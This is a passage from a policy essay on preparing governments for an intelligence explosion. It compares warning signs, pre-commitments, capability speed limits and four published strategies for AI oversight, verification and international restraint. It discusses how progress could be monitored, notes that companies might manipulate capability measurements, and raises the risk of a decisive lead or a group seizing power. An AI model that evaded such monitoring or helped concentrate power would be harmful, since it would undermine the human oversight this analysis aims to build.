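It is safer to wait for a sign that takeoff is gradual. The planner could begin with the mixed plan and move money to slow institutions once several years had passed without an intelligence explosion. If that raised the result in a gradual takeoff from 80 to 87, the average would be 56. The planner wouldn't need a fast warning system, because a gradual takeoff leaves plenty of time to recognize it.

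This supports starting with more emergency preparation than one expects to need, as long as governments can easily scale it back.

### Commitments made before the warning sign

Planners can also commit in advance to take a specific action if a specific sign appears. One reason to commit early is that people agree more easily before they know who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if they reach superintelligence first. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same in both cases, so the argument holds only if a country values the first fifth at more than a fifth of the whole, which is plausible if its main concern is survival.

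Once one side has won, it has no reason to make the promise, and it may have little reason to keep an earlier one unless somebody can enforce it. The same problem arises within a country. Almost everyone would now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, but the people who expect to control the most powerful AI will become less keen on restrictions as their prospects improve.

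The next problem is choosing which sign to watch for. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought academic benchmarks were a poor choice. They preferred capabilities that would matter in practice, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision. These capabilities can change quickly. A government that checked Anthropic's figure for automated research only once a year, in March, would still have been relying on 1% in August 2026, when the figure had reached 26%.

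A calculation by Chan and colleagues illustrates how the time to respond shrinks. They assume full automation, use central estimates of the returns to research, and ignore limits on computing power and data. The quality of AI software doubles in the first 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

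Suppose a government needs six months to act on a warning. In that time, software quality will double about one and a half times if the warning comes at the very beginning, but almost five times if it comes after the third doubling. Long training runs or a shortage of chips could slow the later doublings considerably, but a planner shouldn't count on that.

Officials can reduce the danger by choosing an earlier sign and accepting more false alarms, which is reasonable if the first response is mild, such as sending in more auditors. Legislators can decide beforehand who may order a pause, so that nobody has to find the legal authority during the crisis. The speed limit that Chan and colleagues propose goes further, because a company would have to stop once its systems' capabilities had increased by a set amount in a given period, whether or not officials had noticed anything unusual.

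A slow government is much less of a problem under such a rule, because delay leaves development paused. But the rule requires measurements of capability that companies can't easily manipulate, and foreign rivals must accept similar limits or be far enough behind. It therefore relies on the visibility and verification tools that take longest to arrange.

### Four strategies and the assumptions behind them

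Chan and colleagues include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In their September 2026 paper, they say policymakers should prioritise finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. Besides the measures already described, they suggest public money or computing power for safety research, better medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and tools for citizens to detect unlawful uses of AI by their governments. They want most of these measures ready in advance and activated as evidence arrives.

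RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy has a narrower aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the greatest danger is an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers felt less pressure to strike first once each had weapons that could survive an attack. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and learn to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of AI development.

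RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy is the broadest. Clark describes four parts: a society in which people keep control of their lives alongside AI; a security system that can monitor AI development and verify agreements; reformed national security institutions; and citizens, companies and officials who can respond to shocks. The last part includes emergency plans for leaders to use only in a crisis. The aim is to keep very different strategies available, from developing superintelligence jointly with China to a verified global halt. One option is to build hardened, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails.

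MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an argument about timing more than a national strategy. They advise asking whether each problem can wait for better AI. They think people should begin now if the problem will arrive before that AI does, the opportunity to act will close first, or the solution will take years. They apply this test to questions that the two RAND strategies barely address, including the rights of digital beings and who may settle space.

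All four strategies recommend building capacity before anyone knows how takeoff will go. Chan and colleagues' strategy and the Freedom of Action strategy overlap most, since both include visibility, verification and emergency plans. They are not entirely independent, because Clark, who works at Anthropic and speaks warmly of the RAND strategy, is one of Chan's co-authors. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster "regardless of the course" AGI takes and to keep long-term options open, which is close to the test of a robust preparation.

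The disagreements are about what to do with that capacity. Clark lists five uncertainties that, in RAND's analysis, separate the main strategies:

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress development |
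| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperate | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls stop a rival's programme? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead regardless |

Takeoff speed affects several of these answers, though it isn't on the list itself. In a sudden takeoff, the danger comes sooner after the first warning, countries have less time to agree on restraint, and a small lead is more likely to become decisive. The possibility of a decisive lead is one reason Chan and colleagues want to limit the pace of progress. CNAS (2026) argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world. It would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power by applying it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

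Frelinger and Mueller reject restricting the pace. Chan and colleagues would permit restrictions, and Barnett and Scher think humanity's survival probably depends on them. Researchers also disagree about threats of force. Chan and colleagues want countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

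Governments can pay for auditors, rehearse emergency plans and develop verification equipment before any of these disputes is settled. But keeping every option open is expensive, and some options interfere with others. A country that secretly prepares to win a race will find it harder to persuade its rival to accept inspections, and opening its own laboratories to inspectors would give up some of the secrecy it needs to race. Planners can postpone choosing between racing and inspections for a while, but probably not until they know how fast takeoff will be.
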